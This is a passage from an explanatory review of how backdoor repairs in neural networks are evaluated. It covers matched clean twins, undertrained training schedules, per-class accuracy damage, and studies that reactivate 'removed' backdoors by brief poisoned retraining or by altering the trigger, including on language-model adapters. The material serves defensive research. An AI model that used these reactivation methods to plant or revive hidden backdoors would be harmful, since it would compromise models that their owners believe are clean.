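In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained a never-poisoned control, or "twin", for each poisoned network, using the same architecture, settings and random seed, and gave it the same repair. BackdoorBench does not allow an attack with no altered images, so most twins were trained on data with ten altered images in 50,000. The researchers accepted a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) was below 5%. When they bypassed the restriction and used no altered images, the measured drops in accuracy changed by at most 0.35 percentage points.

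The following figures are for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, averaged over 11 seeds. The accuracies are calculated from the published averages.

| | Before repair | After repair | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned network | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 |
| Never-poisoned twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |
| Gap | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.88 |

Let *P*₀ and *P*₁ be the poisoned network's accuracy before and after the repair, and *T*₀ and *T*₁ the twin's. The reported cost is *P*₀ − *P*₁. Adding and subtracting the twin's loss splits it into two parts:

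*P*₀ − *P*₁ = (*T*₀ − *T*₁) + [(*P*₀ − *P*₁) − (*T*₀ − *T*₁)]

1.01 = 0.13 + 0.88

The first part is the accuracy that a network with no backdoor to remove loses through fine-tuning. The second part depends on the poisoning and equals the amount by which the repair widened the gap between the two networks, from 2.06 points to 2.94.

### What eight repairs cost the twin

The study tests eight defences on the same BadNets networks. One of them, NAD, fine-tunes the network while matching its internal activity to that of a copy that has already been fine-tuned. Another, ANP, prunes the neurons most sensitive to small disturbances. Two others, I-BAU and SAU (the shared-unlearning method), train the network on images altered to mislead it.

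| Repair | Cost to poisoned network (points) | Cost to twin (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.2 | −23.8 |

Seven of the eight repair methods lowered the never-poisoned model's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, ruined its accuracy because the training data contained almost no altered images, so ABL unlearned ordinary ones instead. Fine-pruning slightly raised the poisoned model's accuracy but lowered the never-poisoned model's by about a point.

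Two of the other figures depend on how the repair method decides what to change. BackdoorBench chooses how much ANP prunes by looking at the ASR on the test set, which an owner without the trigger could not do. Under a rule that never uses the ASR, the twin's accuracy loss from ANP rose from 2.49 points to 6.44. Neural Cleanse changes a network only if it detects a backdoor, so its average includes twins that it left unchanged. In a separate set-up, Xu and colleagues forced it to repair every clean network, and these lost 3.40 points of accuracy, compared with 0.78 for poisoned ones. Clean networks lose more because they contain no real trigger to find, so the method has to construct a large, diffuse pattern, and unlearning that does more damage than unlearning the small trigger in a poisoned network.

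An owner who only suspects a backdoor needs both columns. If the chance that the network is poisoned is *p*, the expected accuracy loss from a repair is *p* times the first column plus (1 − *p*) times the second. Here, fine-pruning is expected to lose less accuracy than fine-tuning only if *p* is above about 43%. The researchers found four such reversals with BadNets that passed their statistical test, but none with WaNet or Blended, so the 43% threshold shouldn't be applied to other attacks.

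The accuracy loss also depends on how much clean data the repair uses. In the researchers' own set-up, fine-pruning lowered the accuracy of never-poisoned networks by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The gap between these results is as large as the difference between many competing methods.

### Why the remainder is not the price of removal

The 0.88 points in the fine-tuning example may not measure how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor. The poisoned network was already 2.06 points less accurate than its never-poisoned twin before the repair, and a repair may affect a less accurate network differently, whether or not it has a backdoor. The right comparison would be with a clean network that also starts at 91.65% accuracy, but different ways of making such a network give different answers.

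Xu and colleagues weakened clean networks in two ways. They trained some with random wrong labels on 1% or 3% of the images, and others on only 90% or 75% of the images. Any difference in how much accuracy these networks and their twins lost to a repair had to come from the weaker start. The networks with 3% wrong labels started 1.21 points below their twins and lost 0.65 points less to the repairs, probably because training on clean data undid some of the damage. The networks trained on 75% of the images started 1.12 points below their twins and lost 0.25 points more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

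Scaled up to a starting gap of 2.06 points, the first result implies that a weak start reduces the accuracy lost in a repair by 1.14 points, and the second implies that it increases the loss by 0.41. In the fine-tuning example, the accuracy lost by removing the backdoor would then be 2.02 points or 0.47. Both figures are extrapolated from a different set-up, and the data can't establish which correction is right for a poisoned network. The researchers therefore apply neither and don't claim to know how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor.

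A mistake in their own code is another reason for caution. In an early version of their set-up, the clean images used for the repair were exactly the ones the attacker had altered, now correctly labelled, which made removal unrealistically easy. After they fixed this, successful repairs fell from 47 of 48 to 37, and the part of the accuracy loss that depended on poisoning fell from 1.05 points to 0.02. The mistake did not affect the BackdoorBench results.

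### How an undertrained network makes a repair look free

The learning rate controls how much training adjusts the weights. Researchers usually lower it as training goes on so that the weights can settle, which improves accuracy. BackdoorBench trains its networks for 100 passes through the data and, for most attacks, lowers the rate gradually.

Xu and colleagues found that the learning rate never falls during training for three of the 16 attacks in the version they examined: WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP, whose trigger is a reduction in the number of colours. The settings for these attacks lower the rate in steps, but the first step comes at pass 100, when training is over. The attacks' original code has the same steps in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without moving the steps. An earlier BackdoorBench paper lists this schedule for two of the attacks, but none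 of the 48 repair papers that Xu and colleagues later read mentions that the networks are undertrained.

To test the effect, they swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets, changed nothing else, and repaired the twins with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. Before the swap, repair raised the WaNet twins' accuracy by an average of 1.84 points; after the swap, repair lowered it by 0.78. For the BadNets twins, an average loss of 0.50 points became a gain of 2.08. Over 11 seeds for each combination of twin, schedule and repair, whether accuracy rose or fell matched the schedule in 131 of 132 cases.

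The results for fine-tuning alone show why:

| Twin and learning rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, never lowered (original) | 91.50% | 93.49% | −1.99 |
| WaNet, lowered gradually | 94.18% | 93.67% | +0.51 |
| BadNets, lowered gradually (original) | 93.71% | 93.58% | +0.13 |
| BadNets, never lowered | 91.09% | 93.38% | −2.29 |

The twins started up to 3.1 points apart in accuracy and ended within 0.3 points. Fine-tuning brings these networks to about 93.5% wherever they start, so the accuracy lost is roughly the starting accuracy minus 93.5%. An undertrained network gains accuracy because fine-tuning also trains it further. Its owner would benefit, but fine-tuning would have produced most of that gain even if the network had no backdoor.

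The change of sign also appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and, for fine-tuning, on a VGG19 network. In BackdoorBox, a separate toolkit, WaNet training normally runs for 200 passes and lowers the learning rate. When the researchers cut training to 100 passes, the twin's accuracy started 8.61 points lower, and fine-tuning appeared to raise it by 6.10 points. The common end point is less general, as it does not hold for I-BAU or for fine-pruning on CIFAR-100.

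The schedule also affects the ASR column. With the original schedule, WaNet's backdoor did not fully take hold in three of 11 networks, whose ASR before any repair was only 37% to 75%. Their clean accuracy was normal, so a study that trained one network and did not measure its ASR before repair could credit the repair with removing a backdoor that had never fully taken hold. With the gradual schedule, the backdoor took hold in all 11. For BadNets, the three repairs brought the ASR below 5% in all 33 cases when the rate fell gradually, but in only 15 of 33 when it never fell.

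### What the DER hides, and which claims depend on it

The DER ignores rises in accuracy on the assumption that they are rare, but they are normal on the undertrained networks. Xu and colleagues computed the effect of this rule for five repairs from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. It removed a gain in 13 of 15 cases involving the three attacks with undertrained networks, and in none of 25 cases involving five attacks with fully trained networks. A reader who sees only the DER therefore misses these gains, which are the best clue that something other than backdoor removal has changed the accuracy.

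Some papers reported the gains and treated them as a merit of the method. Of the 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench, 48 propose a defence against backdoors already planted, and one member of the team read all 48 in full. In two of them, the claim that repair does not reduce accuracy depends decisively on the undertrained networks. The TSBD paper reports that average accuracy rose from 91.34% to 91.70% after repair, and the CGD paper reports a gain of 3.4% on WaNet.

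The researchers reran both methods with the original code. On never-poisoned counterparts of the WaNet networks, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points, 38% of its gain on the poisoned networks, and CGD raised it by 2.43 points, 66% of its gain. With the gradual schedule, TSBD lowered the counterparts' accuracy by 2.59 points and CGD lowered it by 0.41. A third paper, on PDB, reports an average accuracy gain on Tiny ImageNet, but the average is positive only because of the WaNet and BPP results. The researchers did not run the experiment that would establish the cause of those results.

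The 48 papers contain only two such claims, each roughly a sentence about a method. The finding also doesn't change how repairs for the same attack rank by accuracy drop. They all start from the same poisoned network, so *P*₀ is the same and the ranking depends only on *P*₁. The starting accuracy matters when someone reads one drop on its own, compares drops between attacks, or averages them over several attacks, as the TSBD paper does.

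The evidence is also limited because all the experiments used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and a few similar architectures, mostly versions of ResNet-18, and nearly all ran on BackdoorBench. When the researchers repeated the schedule swap with only 1% of the training images poisoned, the networks did not learn most of the backdoors, and the researchers counted their four predictions for that test as failed.

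A twin also requires knowing which training images the attacker altered. When this is unknown, an independently trained clean network with the same settings can replace the twin. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, this substitution introduced an average error of between 0.12 and 0.68 points, which is small enough to detect a false gain of two points but too large to measure an accuracy loss of 0.13 points.

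### Why an ASR threshold needs an accuracy floor

Xu and colleagues counted a backdoor as removed if the ASR fell to 5% or less. Some networks passed this test after an early, faulty version of the researchers' ANP code had reduced their accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing on CIFAR-10. These networks no longer responded to the trigger because they could no longer recognise anything. The researchers then also required a repaired network to stay within 20 percentage points of its starting accuracy. In later tests, this requirement disqualified 14 runs of ABL and 48 of a pruning method called RNP.

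A 20-point limit on lost accuracy rejects only badly damaged networks. A network that falls from 92% to 73% still passes, though few owners would accept it. CARE's limit of 3 points is much closer to what they would want. The DER can also favor a repair that destroys a network's accuracy. If a CIFAR-10 network starts with 92% accuracy and an ASR of 95%, and a repair reduces them to 10% and zero, its DER is (0.95 − 0.82 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.565, which is better than the 0.5 for doing nothing.

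Other teams have also found that repair can leave a network with very low accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, ran more than 3,000 experiments with published defences. On CIFAR-100, AIBD brought the average ASR to 0.1% or less at the two lowest poisoning rates, but average accuracy was only about 3%. Without any poisoning, accuracy after AIBD was still only 3.6%. I-BAU's networks averaged 39.6% accuracy without poisoning and between 38.2% and 40.2% with it, so nearly all of that method's effect on accuracy must come from the repair. The researchers ran every method with its default settings and acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they could be.

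### How much evaluation practices differ

Abad and colleagues also reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, published at nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. They found an ASR reported for about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but a clean accuracy for only about 48% and 39%, respectively. Some of the papers are about detecting backdoors, where these measures matter less, but evaluating a repair requires both. Most of the papers did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and the review recommends that every paper report this. Xu and colleagues credit the review for that recommendation and add the matched twin and the split of the accuracy loss.

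The range of test data is also narrow. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, most methods that worked on the small sets either left the backdoor active on ImageNet-1K or reduced accuracy to almost zero. The exception, Metasift, screens the training data before training, so it can't help someone who already has a suspect network. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that most defences reduce accuracy only slightly comes from smaller data sets, the largest being Tiny ImageNet.

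About 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. When Abad and colleagues ran the same BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times, accuracy was stable for most methods, but the ASR varied widely for more than half. For those methods, whether the ASR in a single run falls above or below a 5% threshold may depend largely on chance.

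## Six backdoor repairs checked class by class

Overall accuracy averages over classes, so it can hide most of the damage to a single class, as it did in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network with the bomb sticker. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether repairs do similar damage. They compared the accuracy of every class before and after repairs that counted as successful by attack success rate (ASR) and overall accuracy.

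The main tests use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers trained one network on each data set for each of three triggers: a BadNets patch, a WaNet warp and an Input-Aware pattern. They then applied six repairs: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3, a newer method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. They ran each repair three times on the same starting network, each time with a different random 5% of the training data as the clean images.

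A repair's strength depends on its settings, so the researchers saved several versions of each repaired network. For fine-tuning, they saved nine versions between the first and the hundredth pass through the clean data. They discarded every version with an ASR above 10% and kept the most accurate of the rest. They looked at the separate classes only after making this choice, so they could not have favoured versions with one badly damaged class. Fine-tuning and NAD never brought the Input-Aware ASR down to 10%, which left 48 combinations of data set, trigger and repair.

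### Worst-class loss and tail loss

For each class, Song and colleagues define the loss as

class-wise loss = max(0, accuracy before repair − accuracy after repair)

A class that improves counts as a loss of zero. The worst-class loss is the largest loss in any class. The tail loss is the average loss over the fifth of classes that lost the most, or two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. It is higher when a repair takes nearly 30 points from several classes than when it takes 30 points from only one.

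When all classes have the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in each class. A 50-point loss in one of 100 classes therefore lowers overall accuracy by only half a point. With ten classes, the same loss would lower it by 5 points. This dilution gets worse as the number of classes grows. Gains can also cancel losses, so if one class loses 50 points and another gains 50, overall accuracy doesn't change, however many classes there are.

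### Large losses behind small changes

The table gives some of the results, averaged over the repetitions that met the ASR limit. All columns after the ASR column are in percentage points.

| Data set, trigger and repair | ASR after | Overall change | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, fine-pruning | 2.23% | 0.00 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, ANP | 5.07% | −1.20 | 8.78 | 15.53 |
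| CIFAR-100, BadNets, fine-tuning | 1.81% | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets, ANP | 5.73% | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Input-Aware, D3 | 0.05% | +0.72 | 11.13 | 25.00 |
| GTSRB, Input-Aware, I-BAU | 0.85% | +0.69 | 6.60 | 25.19 |

ANP's repair of the CIFAR-100 BadNets network lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points and accuracy in one class by 52 points. Because that class is one of 100, it accounts for only 0.52 of the 1.91 points. The 20 worst classes lost an average of 12.43 points each, which alone would lower overall accuracy by 2.49 points. The other 80 classes must therefore have had a net gain that raised it by 0.58 points. So averaging over 100 classes diluted the largest losses, and gains in other classes cancelled part of them.

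D3's repair of the Input-Aware network was almost perfect by the usual measures, but it made some classes much less accurate. The ASR fell from 86.25% to 0.05%, overall accuracy rose, and the Defence Effectiveness Rating would be 93.1, which to one decimal place is the most that the starting ASR allows. Yet the worst class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy in each of the three repetitions. The 20 worst classes lost about 223 points in total, while the other 80 gained about 295.

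Some of those gains may come from finishing the network's training. The Input-Aware network started at 63.57% accuracy, 6 points below the WaNet network, and Song and colleagues do not mention lowering the learning rate while training its classifier. Xu and colleagues found that networks trained without lowering the learning rate gain accuracy from further training whether or not they have a backdoor. Song and colleagues also did not repair any unpoisoned networks as controls, so some of the class losses may occur in any network that is repaired this way.

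Overall accuracy held steady or rose in 27 of the 48 combinations. In 13 of those, at least one class lost 10 points or more. None of the 13 is on CIFAR-10, where no class lost more than 2.9 points unless overall accuracy also fell. Researchers who test only on CIFAR-10, as many do, would therefore have seen little of the problem.

### Damage to the target class

A repair is likely to do the most damage to the target class. A trigger makes an image look to the network like a member of that class, so a repair that blocks this effect may also stop the network from recognising real members. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, measured this similarity in backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. The main direction in which a trigger shifted the network's internal features was almost parallel to the direction the final layer uses to recognise the target class. The four triggers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, where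 1 means parallel.

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case with their own repair in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*. Their method runs triggered images through the network, records how strongly each part responds, and scales down the weights where the response is strongest. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 70.5% accuracy and a trigger that made it label images as birds. The repair cut the ASR from 94.53% to zero and overall accuracy to 65.49%, but accuracy on real birds was also zero, apparently because the network had stopped answering "bird".

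They also trained a clean network, which recognised about 61% of birds. If the backdoored network was similar, losing the whole class would lower overall accuracy by about 6 points, but it fell by only 5. Accuracy on the other classes probably rose a little because the network no longer mistook them for birds.

Hsieh and colleagues combine removal and accuracy in a score of their own:

Score = (1 − ASR after ÷ ASR before) × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy of a clean retrained network)

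With 50 images, their repair scored 92.4 out of 100 even though the repaired network recognised no birds. A competing method got nearly the same score, 92.95, with an ASR of 5.28% and 58.1% accuracy on birds.

Two short rounds of fine-tuning, one on clean images and one on triggered images, brought accuracy on birds back to 42% but also raised the ASR to 9.8%. The result was much worse on VGG16 when the researchers assumed that the trigger was unknown and used only clean images. The repair left both the ASR and accuracy on birds at zero, and fine-tuning then restored accuracy on birds to 57.8% and the ASR to 92.2%. Before fine-tuning, the repair had stopped the network from answering "bird" without removing the backdoor, so the ASR of zero did not show that the backdoor was gone.

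The damage also depends on which class the attacker picks. Yu's own method doesn't change the weights, but resets the internal features of images that look unusual to the network. With "aeroplane" as the target, it reduced the average ASR from 99.5% to 7.1%, overall accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on aeroplanes from 96.9% to 84.7%. The ASR was about as low with "automobile" or "cat" as the target, but accuracy on the target class was 93.7% for automobiles and 72.6% for cats.

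In 36 of the 48 combinations that Song and colleagues tested, though, the target class did not have the largest loss in any repetition. ANP is the main exception. The target class had the largest loss in every repetition for five combinations, all of them ANP repairs, including the one with the 52-point loss. On the traffic-sign networks with the WaNet trigger, the target class lost nothing under any of the six repairs, while the largest loss among the other classes ranged from 5.3 to 16.4 points. Checking only the target class, as Hsieh and colleagues and Yu do, would have missed these losses.

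This also limits a diagnostic use that Hsieh and colleagues propose, which is to treat an unusual drop in one class after their repair as a sign that the class is the attacker's target. On CIFAR-10, this identified the right class 80% of the time. The same inference would often work after ANP, but it would identify the wrong class after most of the other repairs.

### Different repairs damage different classes

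Different repairs hurt mostly different classes, so an owner can't rely on watching the same few. Song and colleagues listed the classes in the worst fifth for each repair and compared the lists in pairs, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of classes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, and on CIFAR-100 no pair exceeded 0.40. For two lists of 20 classes, 0.22 means about seven classes in common. Two such lists drawn at random from 100 classes would share four on average, so the overlap is greater than chance.

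Chance errors in the class accuracies would also reduce the overlap, even if the repairs hurt the same classes. Comparing repeated runs of the same repair would show the size of this effect, but the published similarities compare only different repairs. The low figure is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference between repairs than it appears.

The repairs also differ in how many classes they damage. On the CIFAR-10 BadNets network, ANP lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on the target class and by about 2 on the next worst-hit class. NAD lowered accuracy by 18 points on its worst-hit class and by nearly 16 on the second, but overall accuracy also fell by 6.71 points, which would at least have warned readers of an ordinary results table.

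A large loss in one class may occur because the network has started to favour a similar class, rather than because it has forgotten what the class looks like. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied a similar pattern in ordinary training, where randomly altering the training images raises average accuracy but can lower accuracy on individual ImageNet classes by as much as 20%. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, tended to appear together in one picture, or differed only in fine detail. The training had made the network favour one of two closely related classes. CIFAR-100 also has closely related classes, such as maple and oak, or otter and seal. A repair that shifted doubtful trees from "oak" to "maple" would lower accuracy on oaks and raise it on maples, and the two changes would cancel in the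 average. That would be a milder fault than failing to recognise oaks at all, but a similar shift between speed limits in a traffic-sign network could still be dangerous.

### How much of the worst-class loss is chance

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, and CIFAR-10 has 1,000 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). One image therefore changes the accuracy for a CIFAR-100 class by one percentage point. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports pairs of networks that differ only in their random seed but whose accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images differs by more than a point. The paper attributes nearly all of this difference to the limited size of the test set. Such chance differences would be about ten times as large for a class of 100 images.

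Taking the maximum makes this worse, because the class with the largest measured loss is likely to be one whose loss was inflated by chance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, demonstrated the effect by dividing 5,000 simulated people into between five and 150 equal groups and summarising the differences in accuracy in six common ways, several based on the best or worst group. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. They derived a correction for the variance between groups, but not for the maximum.

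As a rough calculation for CIFAR-100, suppose a repair truly harms no class but changes whether the network is right on 20 of the 100 images in each, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in each class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points. Among 100 such classes, the worst would lose about 11 points on average, and the tail loss would be about 6. Fine-tuning's published figures on the BadNets network are not much larger, at 13.67 for the worst class and 7.05 for the tail loss, so they are weak evidence that any particular class suffered.

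D3's figures are harder to attribute to chance. Chance would plausibly have its largest effect if the repaired network's errors were unrelated to the original's. At about 64% accuracy, the two networks would then differ on about 46 images in 100. The expected worst-class loss would be about 17 points and the tail loss about 9.5, both below D3's 25 and 11.1. Because the repair starts from the original weights, the actual effect of chance should be a good deal smaller.

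ANP's 52-point loss is the most reliable of the CIFAR-100 results. It occurred on the target class, which a tester could have chosen in advance, so it does not depend on picking the worst of 100 classes. The standard error for that class is about 5 points. Chance matters much less on CIFAR-10 because its classes are larger. By the same calculation, assuming unrelated errors, the worst class at 91% accuracy would lose about 2 points by chance. Fine-pruning's 1.57-point loss may therefore be due to chance, but ANP's 15.53-point loss is real. So is a 13.8-point loss in another CIFAR-10 test, where a pruning method called RNP lowered overall accuracy by only 2.05 points.

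The three repetitions show that D3's large worst-class loss does not depend on which clean images the repair received. But all three used the same starting network and the same test images, so the loss could still be partly due to chance. If that network happened to do unusually well on the 100 test images of some class, almost any change to it would produce a measured loss on that class in all three repetitions.

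Song and colleagues' tests with other target classes help with the first problem, because each needed a newly trained network. On three CIFAR-100 networks with Input-Aware triggers and different targets, D3 raised overall accuracy by 0.11 to 0.72 points, with a tail loss of 11.1 to 12.9. The test images were still the same, however. A tester could remove the upward bias by using half of them to find the worst class and the other half to measure its loss. On CIFAR-100, that would leave 50 images of that class for the measurement, and in the example with 20 changes per 100 images, the measured loss would have a standard error of about 6 points.

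## Repaired image classifiers attacked a second time

Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive retraining for a new task, but they had not tried to remove it first. In 2024 two teams started from networks whose repairs seemed to have worked, because the attack success rate (ASR) was low, and tried to bring the backdoor back. Min, Qin and colleagues, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly retrained the networks on a small set of images that included a few poisoned ones. Zhu, Liang and Wu, in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, did not change the networks but slightly altered the trigger. Both teams got average ASRs of around 90%.

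Some of the researchers were testing repairs they had helped develop. Four of the five members of Min's team had developed FST, which resets the network's last layers and fine-tunes it on clean images. Zhu and Wu had helped develop FT-SAM.

### Retraining on a few poisoned images

Min and colleagues planted backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks in four ways. BadNets uses a patch as the trigger, Blended uses a pattern blended into the image, and SSBA uses a different pattern for every image, while in LC the poisoned images all keep their correct labels. They applied five existing repairs, including BTI, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. They then retrained each repaired network for a few passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of which were poisoned.

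Two controls went through the same retraining. The first was a never-poisoned network, and the second was a backdoored network that the researchers had repaired by fine-tuning it on correctly labeled images containing the true trigger. The second control shows what a repair achieves when the trigger is known exactly. The averages below come from the published figures for each trigger, on a ResNet-18 network with 5% of its training images poisoned.

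| Network | Average ASR before retraining | Average ASR after retraining | Range over the four triggers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2–8.1% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.4–4.9% |
| Repaired with ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% | 54.9–100% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% | 94.0–100% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% | 72.2–100% |
| Repaired with FST | 0.7% | 93.9% | 85.5–100% |
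| Repaired with BTI | 1.5% | 92.1% | 68.6–100% |

Across all their settings, the researchers report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. Clean accuracy in the networks above changed by less than 2 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that the backdoor had returned. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the never-poisoned networks stayed below 3%, while the repaired ones reached 38% to 100%.

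The paper's claim that the backdoor returns quickly after every repair is true of the averages but not of every network. On ResNet-50, the BadNets ASR after I-BAU rose only to 17.94%. A network trained with the Blended trigger in 1% of its images and repaired with ANP ended at 0.82%, below the never-poisoned control's 2.77%, so by this test the repair succeeded.

### What fast relearning shows

All networks tested with a given trigger received the same number of poisoned images and the same amount of training. A network without a backdoor has to learn the connection between the trigger and the target class from scratch, and it can rarely do so from so few images. If a repaired network does learn the connection, part of it was probably there already.

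The test works only with the right number of images containing the trigger. Min and colleagues used five with the BadNets patch and note that ten would have significantly raised the ASR of a clean network too. They chose the number separately for each trigger, so the size of the gap in the table depends partly on their choice. That choice is less likely to explain why there is a gap at all, because two networks that learn equally fast would show no gap with any number of images.

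The never-poisoned network did not go through a repair, so the comparison can't rule out that pruning or fine-tuning makes any network easier to retrain. The network repaired with the true trigger doesn't settle this either, because it had been trained to classify triggered images correctly, which may have made it resistant to relearning the backdoor. A better comparison would put a matching never-poisoned network through the same repair, as Xu and colleagues did to measure loss of accuracy. Still, if repair makes any network easier to retrain, that effect would have to be remarkably strong to explain why the BadNets ASR reached 100% after all five repairs while the clean network's stayed at 0.2%.

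Later work has mostly confirmed the result. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FT-SAM, retrained networks repaired with BTI, ANP and SAU. The ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean networks again showed no such rise.

Fu and Gao (2026) show most clearly why a control is needed in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They retrained repaired adapters (small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task) on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR of most of the existing repairs they tested had risen from zero to between 91.7% and 100%, while the never-poisoned base model was still at zero. After two passes, these repairs and the base model were all at 100%, so a tester who measured only then could have mistaken a newly learned backdoor for one that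 had survived the repair.

Fu and Gao also used a second never-poisoned control, an adapter trained on harmless data. Its ASR reached only 41.7% after two passes, compared with 100% for the base model. Their smaller tests used 12 prompts, so one reply shifts the ASR by 8.3 points, but the two controls differ by 58.3 points. Whether a repaired model counts as relearning "too fast" can therefore depend on which clean model the tester picks.

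Some relearning tests don't include a never-poisoned model as a baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) presents OrthoPurify, a repair for models that take both images and text. The researchers retrained repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Models repaired by either of two pruning methods regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR of models repaired by OrthoPurify rose substantially more slowly. They conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But they compared it only with the unrepaired model and the two pruning repairs, so their results don't show how fast a never-poisoned model would learn the backdoor. The results are better evidence for the ranking of the repairs than for complete removal.

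### Distance from the backdoored network

Min and colleagues' explanation is that most repairs stop too soon. A repair changes the weights until the ASR is low, which may leave the network only just outside the region where the backdoor works. Retraining would then need to change the weights only slightly to restore the backdoor.

To test this, they mixed the weights of the backdoored network with those of the repaired one:

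*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × *W*(backdoored) + *t* × *W*(repaired)

At *t* = 1 the mixture is the repaired network, and at *t* = 0 it is the backdoored one. With the ordinary repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) climbed above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. With the true-trigger repair, the ASR stayed at or below 2% at that stage and rose only when the backdoored network made up more than 80%.

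This shows that distance and relearning are correlated. To get evidence that distance affects relearning, the researchers built Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), a repair that increases the distance. Like BTI, PAM trains the network on reconstructed triggers, but at each step it computes the correction at a point partway back towards the backdoored network, where the ASR is higher, and applies it to the current weights. A setting called *ρ* determines how far back the point lies.

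| *ρ* | Accuracy after repair | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.03% | 6.33% | 33.29% |
| 0.3 | 93.64% | 2.07% | 10.06% |
| 0.5 | 93.34% | 1.67% | 2.69% |
| 0.7 | 92.12% | 0.50% | 2.62% |
| 0.9 | 91.99% | 1.00% | 0.30% |

These results, for the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10, fit the explanation, since the backdoor returns less when the point is further back, though accuracy falls by about 2 points. The researchers also combined BTI's reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM's fine-tuning, which doesn't deliberately move the network away from the backdoored one. After retraining, the ASR was between 92% and 100% for all four triggers, so the reconstructed triggers alone don't account for PAM's advantage.

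Resistance to relearning depends on how far the network has moved in a particular direction. Fu and Gao took the adapter trained on harmless data and randomly rotated part of its weights. This kept the overall size of its change to the model but scrambled the direction, and the ASR after two passes rose from 41.7% to 100%. Simply moving a network far from where it started may therefore do nothing to prevent relearning.

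PAM is not a general solution. Min and colleagues write that its average ASR after retraining is below 4.5% on all three data sets, but their table shows an average of 7.48% for Tiny ImageNet, including 14.26% for the SSBA trigger. Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that PAM depends on BTI to reconstruct the trigger, and that BTI does this poorly when the backdoor is entangled with the features that the network uses for ordinary images.

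### Altering the trigger

Retraining requires access to the network's weights, which an outside attacker seldom has once the network is in use. Zhu, Liang and Wu asked whether an attacker could reactivate the backdoor by changing only the input. They kept the original trigger and added the same disturbance to every image, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. They used a computer search to find the disturbance that most often produced the target class.

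The experiments covered seven triggers and six repairs on CIFAR-10. After SAU, the most effective repair against the original triggers, the average attack success rate was 2.09% with those triggers and 91.48% with altered ones. Over all six repairs, the average rose from 17.0% to 93.9%. In these tests, the attacker could read the network's weights when searching for altered triggers. When the search could use only the scores that the network returned, the average was 59.9%, and 43.2% for SAU.

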